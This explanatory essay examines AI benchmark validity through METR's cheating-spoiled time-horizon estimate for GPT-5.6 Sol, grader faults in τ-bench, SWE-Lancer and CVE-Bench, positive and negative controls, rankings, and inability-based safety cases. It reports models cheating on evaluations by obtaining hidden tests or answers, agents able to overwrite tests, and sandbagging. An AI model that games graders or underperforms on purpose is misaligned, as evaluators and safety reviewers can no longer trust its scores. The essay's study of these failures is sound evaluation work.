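New tasks remove the advantage of remembering answers, but an exploit that works on one task will often work on others with the same grader. A grader checks for signs of success, such as passing tests, and a model can sometimes produce those signs without completing the task. More capable models may be better at this, so false passes can become more common as models improve.

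The environment may even contain the answer. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) notes that the official environments for SWE-bench Pro can hold records of later changes to the code, including the fix. An agent can copy the fix from there without having remembered it or worked it out. *Cross-Context Verification* cites a 2024 study of the original SWE-bench, which found that about a third of successful solutions were for tasks whose description or comments gave the solution.

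Exploits made it impossible for METR (2026) to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon properly that June. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In some runs, GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information about the hidden tests or the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness, and the estimate depended almost entirely on how it scored those runs:

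| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not reported |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, passes two honestly, fails four and cheats on the other four. Under the three rules, its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 33% if the tester discards those runs, and 60% if cheating counts as success. Without cheating, the model might have passed none of those four tasks or all of them, so the results only place its true rate between 20% and 60%. Because METR has few very long tasks, a handful of such results can change the estimated horizon substantially.

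The low figure comes from METR's standard method, which counts cheating as failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that this figure would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. But the model might have been able to solve some of the tasks it cheated on honestly, in which case the figure understates its ability. Any cheating that METR failed to detect would inflate the figure.

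Harding and Sharadin's account supports discarding these runs, since a model that targets the grader isn't trying to do the task. But discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. The highest estimate gives the model credit for tasks it didn't solve as intended, and is far beyond the range where METR considers its suite reliable.

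METR also thinks that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so a different set-up might have produced different figures. It therefore doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement of what GPT-5.6 Sol can do. METR based its view that the model wasn't significantly beyond the state of the art on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the post before METR could publish it, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

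## How can one check that an evaluation is able to tell the difference?

The most direct way is to give the test to people or systems whose ability the evaluators already know. Drug researchers judge a trial's assay sensitivity partly from the record of earlier trials, but AI evaluators can run positive and negative controls on the test itself, often within a day. They need several controls because each catches faults that the others miss, and it makes sense to begin with those that take the least effort.

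### A test of plan revision

Suppose researchers want to know whether an agent revises a plan when it learns something new. They write 100 tasks in which the agent books a business trip on a simulated travel site and then receives an email. In 90 of the tasks, the news in the email means the plan no longer works, perhaps because the meeting has moved to another city. In the other ten, the news doesn't affect the plan, and the agent should leave the bookings alone. Without those ten, an agent could do well by rebooking after every email. A script passes the agent if the final bookings fit both the original request and the news.

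If a new model scores 10%, it may be unable to revise plans, but it may also have struggled with the travel site, never opened the email, or made sensible changes that the script rejected.

### The reference solution and the empty solution

The researchers first run their own solution to each task. If it fails, the task or its grader is broken. If it passes, the task can be passed, but, as with the Terminal-Bench tasks, the instructions may still omit something essential and the grader may reject a different but equally good solution.

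Next they run an agent that does nothing, which should score zero. Suppose it scores 10% instead, because in the ten tasks with harmless news the script checks only that the agent didn't change its bookings after the email. An agent that never booked a trip has changed nothing, so it passes all ten. The new model's 10% is then no better than the score for doing nothing, and running the reference solution did not reveal this.

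τ-bench, in which agents handle customer requests, had this fault. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that a do-nothing agent passed 38% of its airline tasks, more than the 35% reported for an agent built on GPT-4o. Some customers ask for things the airline's rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent is supposed to look up the ticket and refuse. The grader checked only that the database stayed the same, as it also does when the agent ignores the customer. The do-nothing agent passed 6% of the retail tasks too, and about 4% of WebArena, a test of using websites. An agent that answered every τ-bench customer by printing out the whole database did slightly better, with 40% on the airline tasks and 9.6% on the retail ones.

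### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues' main product is a checklist whose first two parts cover task validity and outcome validity. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability in question. Outcome validity means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent solved the task. The items include clearing leftover files between tasks, keeping the answers out of the agent's reach and checking that an agent can't pass by listing every possible answer. A third part covers what the benchmark's makers should report.

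They applied it to ten well-known agent benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Lancer, KernelBench, BIRD, Cybench, MLE-bench, GAIA, τ-bench, WebArena and OSWorld. Seven fell short on task validity, seven on outcome validity, and all ten on reporting.

Those counts sound worse than they are, because a single missed item is enough. MLE-bench is among the seven with weak task validity only because its prompt doesn't state the versions of tools such as Python. SWE-Lancer is there because an agent could overwrite the hidden tests. The two kinds of validity also blur into each other. The paper introduces τ-bench as an example of poor task validity, but its detailed score sheet counts the fault against the grader. The measured effects are more useful:

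| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (airline) | Doing nothing counts as a correct refusal | Do-nothing agent scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer | Agent can replace the tests with one that always passes | 100% possible without solving any task |
| KernelBench | Grader tries too few kinds of input | Share of correct programs overstated by about 31 points |
| WebArena | Grader accepts padded or empty answers | Scores overstated by 1.4 to 5.2 points |
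| OSWorld (Chrome tasks) | Live websites changed, breaking 13 of 46 tasks | One agent's score understated by 28 points |

According to the score sheets, six of the ten benchmarks had something that could serve as an automatic reference solution, and six reported results for people or another non-AI baseline. Only GAIA reported results for a trivial system (a search engine), even though that is the easiest of the three controls to run.

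The paper documents one repair, to an eleventh benchmark called CVE-Bench, in which agents attack web applications. One attack makes a database pause with the command SLEEP. The grader gave credit if the word appeared in the database's log, even if the command had never run, which overstated success by 32.5 points. In trial runs, agents also kept passing one type of attack, and the researchers discovered that the agents could reach the target server through a shortcut in the network. Closing the shortcut lowered success rates by 10 points. The findings on the other ten benchmarks describe the versions that Zhu and colleagues examined, and later versions may differ. OpenAI eventually gave up on one of them, SWE-bench Verified, instead of repairing it.

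### Controls for a grader that is itself a model

If there are too many acceptable trips to list in a script, the researchers might use a language model to judge the bookings. They then need controls for the judge too. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) gave judges pairs of identical answers, which the judges should call ties, and pairs in which the dataset's labels marked one answer as better.

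A judge that always answers "tie" would be perfect on pairs of identical answers but useless for grading, so passing that control doesn't imply that a judge can pick the better of two different answers. Two judge models called all 102 identical pairs a tie with both a neutral and a strict prompt. When one answer was better, they chose it in 82% and 87% of pairs with the neutral prompt, but in only 59% and 79% with the strict one. In a smaller experiment, a strict prompt stopped one judge from preferring one of two equally good answers, which it had done 26% of the time, but also cut its success at spotting the smallest real difference from 94% to 50%.

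For the travel test, the researchers could give the judge some correct sets of bookings and some with a single planted error, such as a hotel in the city where the meeting is no longer taking place.

### Someone known to have the ability

The researchers now ask a few experienced office assistants to take the travel test, and the assistants pass 93% of the tasks. None of them has seen the reference solutions, so their passes show that the instructions are clear enough and that the script accepts trips its author didn't plan, neither of which the reference solution had established.

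*An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports an unusually clear result of this kind. It introduces ActiveVision, a benchmark that tests whether models can keep returning to an image while they reason. Its 85 questions cover 17 tasks, such as following a tangled rope from end to end and listing the labels along it. Three people scored 97.6%, 96.5% and 94.1%, averaging 96.1%, and took about half a minute per question. The best of six models, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, scored 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%.

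The human scores matter here because an image generator redrew each exact diagram to look like a photograph. It could easily have added a crossing to a rope or merged two fields, which would have made the answer key wrong. But one person answered 83 of the 85 questions correctly, so at most two can be impossible to answer as the key requires. Testing three people is enough to establish that, but not to estimate how well people in general would do.

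The human results aren't enough to establish why the models fail. The people could look back at the picture, but they also have good eyesight, long practice with shadows and textures, and a different way of receiving the image. A model could have the ability that Zhang and colleagues call active observation and still fail because it receives too little detail, or because a cobblestone pavement hides the lines it has to follow. A human control estimates how often a capable person passes, but the likelihood ratio depends on how often a capable model passes, which could be lower.

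Zhang and colleagues raised GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from none to the maximum, which made each question nearly a hundred times as expensive but lifted the score only from 2.4% to 10.6%, so a shortage of thinking time isn't the main problem. The questions and answers also fit the plain diagrams the generator worked from, so running the models on those diagrams would show how much of the failure comes from realistic textures.

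The results for individual tasks are much less certain than the total. GPT-5.5 scored zero on 11 of the 17 tasks, but each task has only five questions, and a model with a 45% success rate would miss all five about one time in twenty.

### Taking the ability away

A person might pass the travel test without needing the email. To find out, the researchers hide the email from the assistants and run the test again. The assistants' score falls from 93% to 9%, because the original plan works only in the ten tasks where the news is harmless, and they fail one of those. Knowing the news therefore accounts for 84 percentage points of their original score. DolphinBench applies the same check to its memory tasks.

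Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 without the images, and it answered two of the 85 questions correctly, which rules out easy guessing. But they ran this control with reasoning switched off, and at that setting the model also got only two right with the images. The natural comparison for its best score of nine is a run without images at the highest reasoning setting.

A good negative control should also be designed to score as high as it can without the ability being tested. The text-only model that beat radiologists on a chest X-ray benchmark, described earlier, is a much tougher control than an agent that does nothing. For the travel test, the researchers could write a script that ignores the email and postpones every booking by a day. If that script scored 40%, many passes would show only that delaying a trip often works.

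### Graded difficulty and the demands of a task

The researchers can also vary how much revision a task requires, to see where an agent starts to fail. For example, they might write tasks in which the news affects one, three or eight bookings. An agent that manages one change but not eight can revise plans up to a point. If an agent fails equally at every level, its problem may have nothing to do with revision.

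ActiveVision has some of this variation in difficulty. On its counting tasks, models undercounted more as the number of objects grew, as one would expect if they hadn't finished scanning the picture. On its tracing tasks, they usually went wrong within the first step or two, but even the shortest path has six. Those paths are too long to show what the models can trace, so paths of one or two steps would be more informative.

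Tasks can get harder for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. If the tasks with eight changes also have the longest emails and the most complicated prices, a falling score might reflect reading or arithmetic. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for examining this, called ADeLe. A language model (GPT-4o) uses detailed written criteria to rate each task from 0 to 5 on 18 scales, including logical reasoning, attention and several kinds of knowledge. On the quantitative reasoning scale, a simple sum would rate low and an Olympiad proof much higher. The project's website, Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*, describes a collection of 16,108 rated items from 20 benchmarks.

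To build a model's profile, the researchers measure how its success rate falls as the demand on one scale rises. Its score for that ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. This resembles item response theory, but an item's difficulty comes from the written criteria, not from how other models did on it. So a profile requires results from only one model and doesn't change when researchers add models to the comparison.

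Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary by one of the institutions involved, reports profiles for 15 models and describes two common weaknesses in benchmarks. Many don't isolate the ability they are meant to measure. For instance, a test of logical reasoning may also depend heavily on specialist knowledge. Others cover only a narrow range of difficulty. The same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" benchmark and below 15% on a more demanding one.

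Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) presents this as resolving the debate over whether AI can reason, since the opposing studies used tests of different difficulty. The difference in difficulty probably explains much of the disagreement, but it doesn't explain cases like the unsolvable River Crossing puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking*.

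Profiles can also predict whether a model will pass a task it hasn't taken. Microsoft reports about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B, better than traditional methods. How good that is depends on how often the models pass. If a model passed 80% of the tasks, someone who always predicted a pass would be right 80% of the time.

For the travel test, ADeLe's ratings could reveal unintended demands before anyone runs an agent. Confirming that the tasks require plan revision would take at least a new scale. *Scales++* (2025), which reuses the method, lists 16 scales, and none is about changing a plan. The closest are "critical thinking processes" and "identifying relevant information". The ratings also record what a task appears to demand, but a model that remembers the answer doesn't need to do the reasoning.

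### Graded help

The researchers can also keep the tasks the same and give the agent more and more assistance. Suppose the new model gets these scores on the travel test:

| Help given | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| A reminder to check the inbox | 12% |
| The email pasted into the conversation | 14% |
| A note saying which booking no longer works | 47% |
| Exact instructions on what to cancel and what to book | 88% |

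The last row shows that the model can operate the travel site, including its cancellation forms, and that the script accepts its work. The model can also often fix a problem once someone points it out, but it rarely notices that the news has created one.

If the reminder alone had raised the score to 80%, the researchers would instead conclude that the model could revise plans but wasn't reading its email. They should decide before seeing the scores whether "revising a plan after new evidence" includes looking for the evidence. If it does, a model that doesn't read its email would count as lacking the ability.

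Zhang and colleagues gave their models powerful help by letting coding agents write image-analysis programs. The agent built on Claude Fable 5 reached 50.6%, the one on GPT-5.5 37.6% and the one on Claude Opus 4.8 24.7%. So these models evidently understood many of the questions they had failed. But the programs supply a different ability rather than uncovering a hidden one, because the software separates colours and counts regions so that the model doesn't have to do so by sight. The agents often didn't notice when the software went wrong. In one maze, for example, an agent's program mistook a shadowed hedge for a path, and the agent submitted a route that went through the hedge.

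### Reading the transcripts

The last check is whether the agent reached the decisive moment. In the travel test, this comes when the agent has opened the email and the old plan no longer works. The environment can automatically log most of this, including when the email arrived, whether the agent opened it and which bookings it changed afterwards. Someone should still read a sample of runs, including some passes, because an agent may have passed by booking a flexible ticket at the start and never had to revise anything.

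Logged actions are better evidence than the agent's account of its reasons, which may be incomplete or wrong. Readers can also be biased, because someone who knows that a run failed will easily find a sentence that seems to explain the failure. This is less likely when two people classify the runs separately, without seeing the scores.

### When a 10% score is informative

Here are three sets of results for the travel test. The model's score is 10% in each.

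| Check | Test A | Test B | Test C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Empty solution | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Office assistants | 93% | 93% | 13% |
| Email hidden, assistants or model | 9% | 9% | 10% |
| Model told exactly what to change | 88% | 12% | 12% |
| Runs in which the model opened the email | 96% | 14% | 96% |
| **Model's score** | **10%** | **10%** | **10%** |

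The score in Test A is strong evidence that the model doesn't revise plans in this setting. A model that always worked out the right changes should score about 88%, and one that never did should score about 9%. The gap is 79 points, so 100 tasks are plenty to distinguish the two cases.

In Test B, the tasks are just as good, and the reference solution, the empty solution and the assistants give the same results. But this model can hardly use the travel site and completes only a few simple trips, most of them among the ten with harmless news. Even if it always decided correctly what to change, it would score only about 12%. If the tasks are independent, a score of 10% lowers the probability that it has this ability from 50% to about 46.5%. Evaluators who stopped after testing people would have mistaken trouble with a website for an inability to revise plans.

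Test C has a bad grader, which rewards inaction in ten tasks and accepts only the author's own choice of trains in most of the others. Even the assistants fail the test, and the model may have revised dozens of plans sensibly without getting credit.

The 10% is undetermined in both Test B and Test C, but the remedies differ. In Test B the researchers should give the model a travel site it can use, and in Test C they should repair the grader and rerun everything.

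### When nobody has the ability

These checks assume that someone can pass the test, but nobody can for some of the abilities that matter most in frontier models. Suppose the task is to run a relief operation with 5,000 flights, revising the plan as hundreds of reports arrive every hour, and no person, team or existing system can do this well in the time allowed. If every model scores near zero, there is no positive control to show that a capable model would have scored higher.

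CruxBench has this difficulty. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, test whether models can ask informative questions about the future. A model sees up to ten news articles and a question from a prediction market, such as whether thieves' haul of jewels from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year. It has to propose a smaller question that will be settled within a given month and whose answer should shift people's beliefs about the main one. If the market's probability moves from p to p′ around the time the smaller question is settled, the model earns:

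score = p′ log₂(p′ / p) + (1 − p′) log₂((1 − p′) / (1 − p))

On 293 market questions, the best of eight models, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits. Choosing a random moment in the month would score 0.007 bits, and a hindsight oracle that picks the moment when the market moved most would score 0.129. Starting from a probability of 50%, these scores correspond to moves to about 57%, 55% and 71%, respectively.

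Claude therefore covers about 7% of the distance from random timing to the oracle. This low figure doesn't by itself show that Claude forecasts badly, because the oracle isn't a positive control. The largest move in a month may come from noise or from an event that nobody could have foreseen, and Dai and colleagues call the oracle a ceiling that perhaps no real system can fully reach. Claude is close to the limit if the best possible forecaster would earn 0.02 bits, but far below it if the figure is 0.08.

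The random baseline is more useful, since a model that beats it has done something right. Three of the eight models beat it at the 5% significance level, without correction for multiple tests. But the score depends only on when the smaller question is settled, not on its content. For the jewels, Claude asked whether police would identify or arrest a suspect, and scored 0.135 bits when they made two arrests. DeepSeek-V3.1 also required formal charges, which came four days later, and scored 0.002 bits. A model could also beat random timing just by knowing when a court or central bank is due to announce a decision. As a separate check, Dai and colleagues gave the settled questions to other forecasting models. Claude's questions reduced those models' average squared error from 0.198 to 0.176, so they contained useful information.

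Evaluators have three partial substitutes for a missing positive control.

One way to check is to plant the ability in a model. The researchers could train a model on the hidden rules that generate the relief operation's reports, or give it a private note saying which reports matter and why. If that model scores no better than an ordinary one, the test couldn't have detected the ability in this form, and they should look for the fault. Singh used planted knowledge this way to show that paraphrasing is a weak check for contamination. Success is less conclusive. It shows that the environment and grader can register a good performance, but a model that had developed the ability on its own might approach the task differently and meet obstacles that the planted one never did.

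Partial help is easier to arrange and can show where a model fails. If a model has the right list of disrupted flights and still can't reschedule them, reading the reports isn't its only problem. If it succeeds, the rest of the task is evidently feasible, but compiling the list may have been the hardest part. People can also be given help, such as extra time. If a team with a month to work on one hour of reports produced a good plan, that would confirm that the reports contain enough information, but not that anything could do the same work in an hour.

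Tasks with verifiable answers can test furthest beyond existing abilities, because a designer can often check a solution without being able to find one. For example, anyone with a computer can multiply two very large prime numbers and then ask for the factors. Similarly, the researchers could start with a working flight schedule, disrupt it and keep the original as proof that a solution exists. A program can then check any schedule a model proposes. Passing many fresh cases is excellent evidence that a model has the ability, even though nobody had it before. A failure is still hard to interpret, because a solution can exist even if the reports and the time allowed aren't enough to find it.

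These substitutes work best with tasks of graded difficulty. Suppose people can revise plans with 20, 50 and 200 flights, the controls work at each of these sizes, and a model with a planted ability succeeds at 5,000. If a new model succeeds at 200 flights but fails at 5,000, the researchers have fairly good evidence that its limit lies between those sizes. If they test only the largest size, without any controls, a score of zero could reflect either the model's limits or a flaw in the test.

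## What should be concluded when an evaluation cannot answer?

Evaluators should report that the question is still open. If a test couldn't have detected an ability, a low score on it is not a finding that the model lacks that ability. There are therefore three possible verdicts, illustrated here with the travel test:

| Verdict | Evidence it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shown present | A genuine success on a task that a system without the ability would almost never pass | The model fixes a trip that needed several changes, and the transcript shows no shortcut |
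| Shown absent to a stated degree | Failures on a test that would have caught the ability, with the conditions and the remaining doubt spelled out | Test A, where the model scored 10% but could make the changes when told what they were |
| Undetermined | Results that were about as likely with the ability as without it | Test B, where the model couldn't use the website, and Test C, where the grader was bad |

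Whether an evaluation can give an answer should be judged separately for each question. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. That is good evidence that the model can complete most tasks that take a person an hour, but it leaves open whether the model can complete half of those that take 40 hours. Lee points out that the estimate was twice the figure for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. With so wide an interval, this apparent sudden acceleration in AI progress may have been a statistical artefact.

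"Undetermined" means that this test gives no reason to change whatever estimate people had before, not that the model has a 50% chance of having the ability. People may still have good evidence from elsewhere. When cheating spoiled METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR relied on the long-term trend and other benchmarks instead. Such cases may become common. *The Automated Understudy*, an essay on AI benchmarks, quotes a July 2026 report in which the UK's AI Security Institute said that every model it had tested for cheating had attempted it.

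### Why one success can be enough

Evaluators can show that a model has an ability by finding one set of conditions under which it reliably succeeds, but to show that it lacks the ability, they have to rule out success under all suitable conditions, including untried prompts and tools.

A single success is convincing only if the model achieved it by itself and could hardly have done so without the ability. Factoring a newly generated, very large number meets that standard, unlike picking the right answer from four options. One such success refutes the claim that a model can never do the task, but showing that it can do the task reliably takes several. If a model passes its only attempt, its true success rate could be as low as 5% at the usual 95% confidence level. If it passes ten attempts out of ten, the rate is probably at least 74%.

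A claim that a model lacks an ability should include an upper limit on its success rate. A hundred failures in a hundred independent attempts put that limit at about 3%, again at 95% confidence, but only for similar tasks in the same set-up. The claim should also allow for unnoticed faults in the test. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a hidden fault that would make even a capable model fail every task. If the probability that the model has the ability starts at 50%, no number of failures can bring it below 0.05 / 1.05, or 4.8%. Lowering it further requires checking the test for faults.

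### If every failure can be blamed on the test

The previous sections attributed failures to missing packages, wrong answer keys, short budgets, harnesses that lose information and strict graders. If someone can always suggest another fault, a claim that a model can't do something might seem impossible to confirm or refute.

Philosophers of science know this as the Duhem-Quine problem. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone, because deriving a prediction from it takes further assumptions about the instruments and the conditions. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the point in 1951 from physics to everything we believe. For a benchmark, the argument runs:

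A model will pass if it has the ability and tries, the task is solvable, the harness is adequate, and the grader is accurate.

It did not pass.

Therefore at least one of those five statements is false.

We can't tell by logic alone which assumption is false. Someone convinced that the model has the ability can always reject one of the other four assumptions instead. A sceptic can likewise dismiss a pass by attributing it to memorised answers or an exploited grader.

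The machine-learning researcher Ben Recht makes a related complaint in *Benchmarking Culture*. He considers "Y is not predictable from X" an invalid claim for an AI paper because it is impossible to refute. But in his own example, a high-school student refutes it by changing the rules slightly. His example shows a claim that nobody can confirm but that one good demonstration can refute, and the same is true of "this model can't do X". Allowing unlimited excuses for failure mainly makes it hard to refute the opposite claim, that the model can do X.

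Blaming the test is sometimes right, as the history of astronomy shows. In the 1840s Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier blamed an unseen planet instead of the theory and calculated where the planet should be, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune close to that spot. He later blamed another unseen planet, Vulcan, for an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Nobody found Vulcan, and in 1915 Einstein explained the oddity with a new theory of gravity. Both excuses were reasonable when Le Verrier made them, because each gave astronomers a place to look.

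Anyone who blames a model's failure on a flaw in the benchmark should likewise predict what will happen once the flaw is fixed. OpenAI's complaint about the ARC-AGI-3 harness led to a correct prediction, since GPT-6 Astra scored far higher once it could keep its reasoning. The idea that models failed the Tower of Hanoi because the answers were too long led to a wrong one, at least for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which still failed when it had to give only a few moves at a time.

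Controls such as the reference solution let evaluators check many of these assumptions before they know the model's score. Evaluators should also decide in advance which runs to discard, what counts as cheating, how often to retry and what score would count as failure. In the working definition that Recht developed with Deb Raji, evaluation compares a system's performance with "articulated expectations", and expectations written after the results are known can be made to fit any result.

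The rules for discarding runs have to apply equally to passes and failures. Suppose a model passes 30 of 100 runs, and a fifth of the passes and a fifth of the failures are invalid. Evaluators who check only the failures, looking for broken tasks, will discard 14 runs and report 30 out of 86, or 35%. Those who check only the passes, looking for cheating, will discard six and report 24 out of 94, or 26%. Two honest teams could therefore differ by nine points. Checking both passes and failures gives 24 out of 80, which is 30% again.

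These precautions don't solve Duhem's problem completely. Every control rests on assumptions, for example that a task people can do is also fair to a model. Some abilities have no positive control because nobody has them yet. Rules fixed in advance can also be wrong. If evaluators find that their grader rejects correct answers, they should repair it and rerun every model, even though this departs from the plan.

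The hardest cases are elicitation methods that nobody has invented yet and models that fail on purpose. No list of criteria can cover an unknown prompting technique, and testing a person or another model as a control can't show whether this model was trying. Evaluators who conclude that a model lacks an ability should therefore give the date and describe how hard they tried to elicit it. Like most scientific findings, their conclusion is provisional, and they should withdraw it if a better method works. Someone who still insists that the model has the ability has no evidence if they can't name a fault in the evaluation or an experiment that would reveal one.

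### When rankings survive

An evaluation that can't establish whether a model has an ability may still show which of two models is better. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, bases his defence of benchmarks on this. Yet he accepts nearly all of the critics' objections in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, where he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) summarises his view of them as "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable".

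His best evidence comes from image recognition in the 2010s, when researchers competed for years on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes. Models ranked in largely the same order across datasets, although a model's accuracy on one dataset was a poor guide to its accuracy on another, even a similar one. Researchers also built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web data, matching ImageNet in size but differing from it as much as possible in everything else. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the ranking was the same.

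One would expect this when a benchmark's faults affect every model alike. The earlier grader, which rejects a third of correct answers, would turn scores of 60% and 45% into 40% and 30%, which are both wrong but in the right order. *Benchmark Transparency* (2024) found something similar by varying which test examples it sampled, for instance choosing harder or noisier ones. Rankings changed less than scores, although some still changed significantly.

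Hardt thinks that language models have weakened this defence. The ImageNet designs could all be trained on the same data, whereas today's models learn from different and mostly undisclosed collections, so one model may have had far more practice for a given test than another. On leaderboards that combine many tests, adding an irrelevant model can also change the order at the top. Suppose a leaderboard ranks two models, A and B, by their average rank on two tests. A wins the first and B wins the second, so they tie. Then someone adds a weaker model, C, which comes between A and B on the first test and last on the second. A's average rank stays at 1.5 but B's goes from 1.5 to 2, so A leads, although neither A nor B has changed.

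Hardt's remedy for unequal practice is to train every model on the same examples for each benchmark before testing it. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks before and after this training. Average agreement between the rankings from two benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76, as measured by Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks put a typical pair of models in the same order 76% of the time before the training and 88% after it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The method needs a training set for each benchmark, but a follow-up, *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026), reports similar gains without one.

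The models in the main experiment had at most 14 billion parameters, and some were tiny, so many pairs were easy to rank. Frontier models are often much closer in ability. Zhang and colleagues also left out six benchmarks because of anomalies in training, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve. Leaving these out may have made the method look more reliable than it is. Finally, a ranking after extra training shows what models can do with that training, which is not always what they can do now.

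Hardt's work supports using benchmarks to decide which of several models to build on, or whether a new training method beats an old one. Neither decision requires knowing what a score of 60% means. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes how such comparisons came to dominate machine learning, where a new algorithm is justified largely by beating the previous best score.

A ranking doesn't show whether even the best model can do a particular task, because all the ranked models may be able to do it, or none. It also doesn't show which ability put the models in that order. After the extra training, a single factor accounted for 86% of the variation in Zhang and colleagues' scores. The benchmarks agree so well largely because the same models tend to do better on all of them, whether the subject is medicine or grammar. So the rankings are good evidence of general potential but weaker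 evidence of ability in medicine.

A ranking could show whether a model has a specific ability if it included test-takers whose real-world skill is known. For example, if a model scores below novice hackers on a sound hacking test, it probably can't do what they can. But people and models differ in far more ways than two models do, and a faulty harness or confusing interface may hold back only the model. The assumption that faults affect all test-takers equally is therefore weakest when models are compared with people, and safety decisions often depend on that comparison.

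### Inability arguments

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Nuclear plants, railways and aircraft have them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a safety case for a current model. It relies on an inability argument, the claim that the model is too weak to cause serious harm even if it tries to. Developers like this argument because it is simple. If a model can't help anyone build a weapon, it hardly matters whether its safeguards work.

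The argument still depends on six premises, which Clymer and colleagues list in *Safety Cases* (2024). A red team must have identified the ways in which people or the AI system could cause unacceptable harm, and it must be about as good at this as the people and systems it is worried about. It must have designed proxy tasks such that a model that can't do them can't cause the harm either. The model must fail those tasks even after fine-tuning (additional training) on them, and fine-tuning must reliably bring out the model's abilities. Finally, the model must stay incapable for as long as it is in use, even if it is modified. If each premise independently had a 95% chance of being true, there would be only a 74% chance that all six were true.

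In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) work through a cyberattack example, considering whether a model could help someone with technical skills but no security training find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a prepared system to retrieve a hidden string of characters. Evaluators set the threshold by measuring how well people at different skill levels do on the exercises without the model. The model passes the safety test if it doesn't raise an untrained person to the level of the next group up, which the template calls cybersecurity apprentices.

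The template treats the proxy tasks as adequate only if failing them implies that the danger is of no concern. When a result is undetermined, failure doesn't imply this. If a missing package stops every model from starting the exercises, even a model able to attack a power station would fail them. A safety case built on that failure would be no stronger than one with no test, and it might do more damage because readers would think that someone had checked for the danger.

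On an ordinary benchmark, such as a coding test, faults that lower scores make a product look worse, so its developer has a commercial reason to find them, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Pro and the ARC-AGI-3 harness. On a test for dangerous abilities, the same faults make the product look safer. Goemans and colleagues note that their argument could fail in a similar way if pressure to release a model led evaluators to choose tasks it does badly on. Outside reviewers should therefore look hardest for faults when a reassuring result depends on the model failing the tasks.

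Weak elicitation can also defeat the argument. When the threat comes from the most sophisticated attackers, Goemans and colleagues want evaluators to keep improving the prompts, tools and fine-tuning until further effort brings little gain. They accept that this may not be enough, since a government might train the model further on private data about software weaknesses. They therefore propose a conservative threshold, low enough that a moderately better attacker still couldn't do serious harm. They also discuss sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. In 2024 they thought frontier models were very unlikely to be capable of it, but the *International AI Safety Report*, discussed below, now says that researchers have observed it in experiments.

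The template includes no inability argument for kinds of attack that nobody has foreseen, because there is nothing to test. It relies instead on monitoring the model after release, revising the safety case when something new turns up, and being able to take the model offline quickly. Developers could use the same approach when a test exists but its result is undetermined. Goemans and colleagues describe two other arguments developers could make, that safeguards prevent the harm or that the model won't choose to cause it, and each needs its own evidence. A developer that has published a model's weights (the internal parameters, which anyone can then copy and run) can't take the model offline, so an open release depends more heavily on tests done beforehand.

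### Acting on "cannot rule out"

Developers have already had to decide what to do with undetermined results. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than a hundred experts, records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. The trial of laboratory novices described earlier is evidence against a very large benefit from models of that period, but it couldn't rule out a doubling of the novices' success rate. It is therefore still unclear whether those safeguards were necessary.

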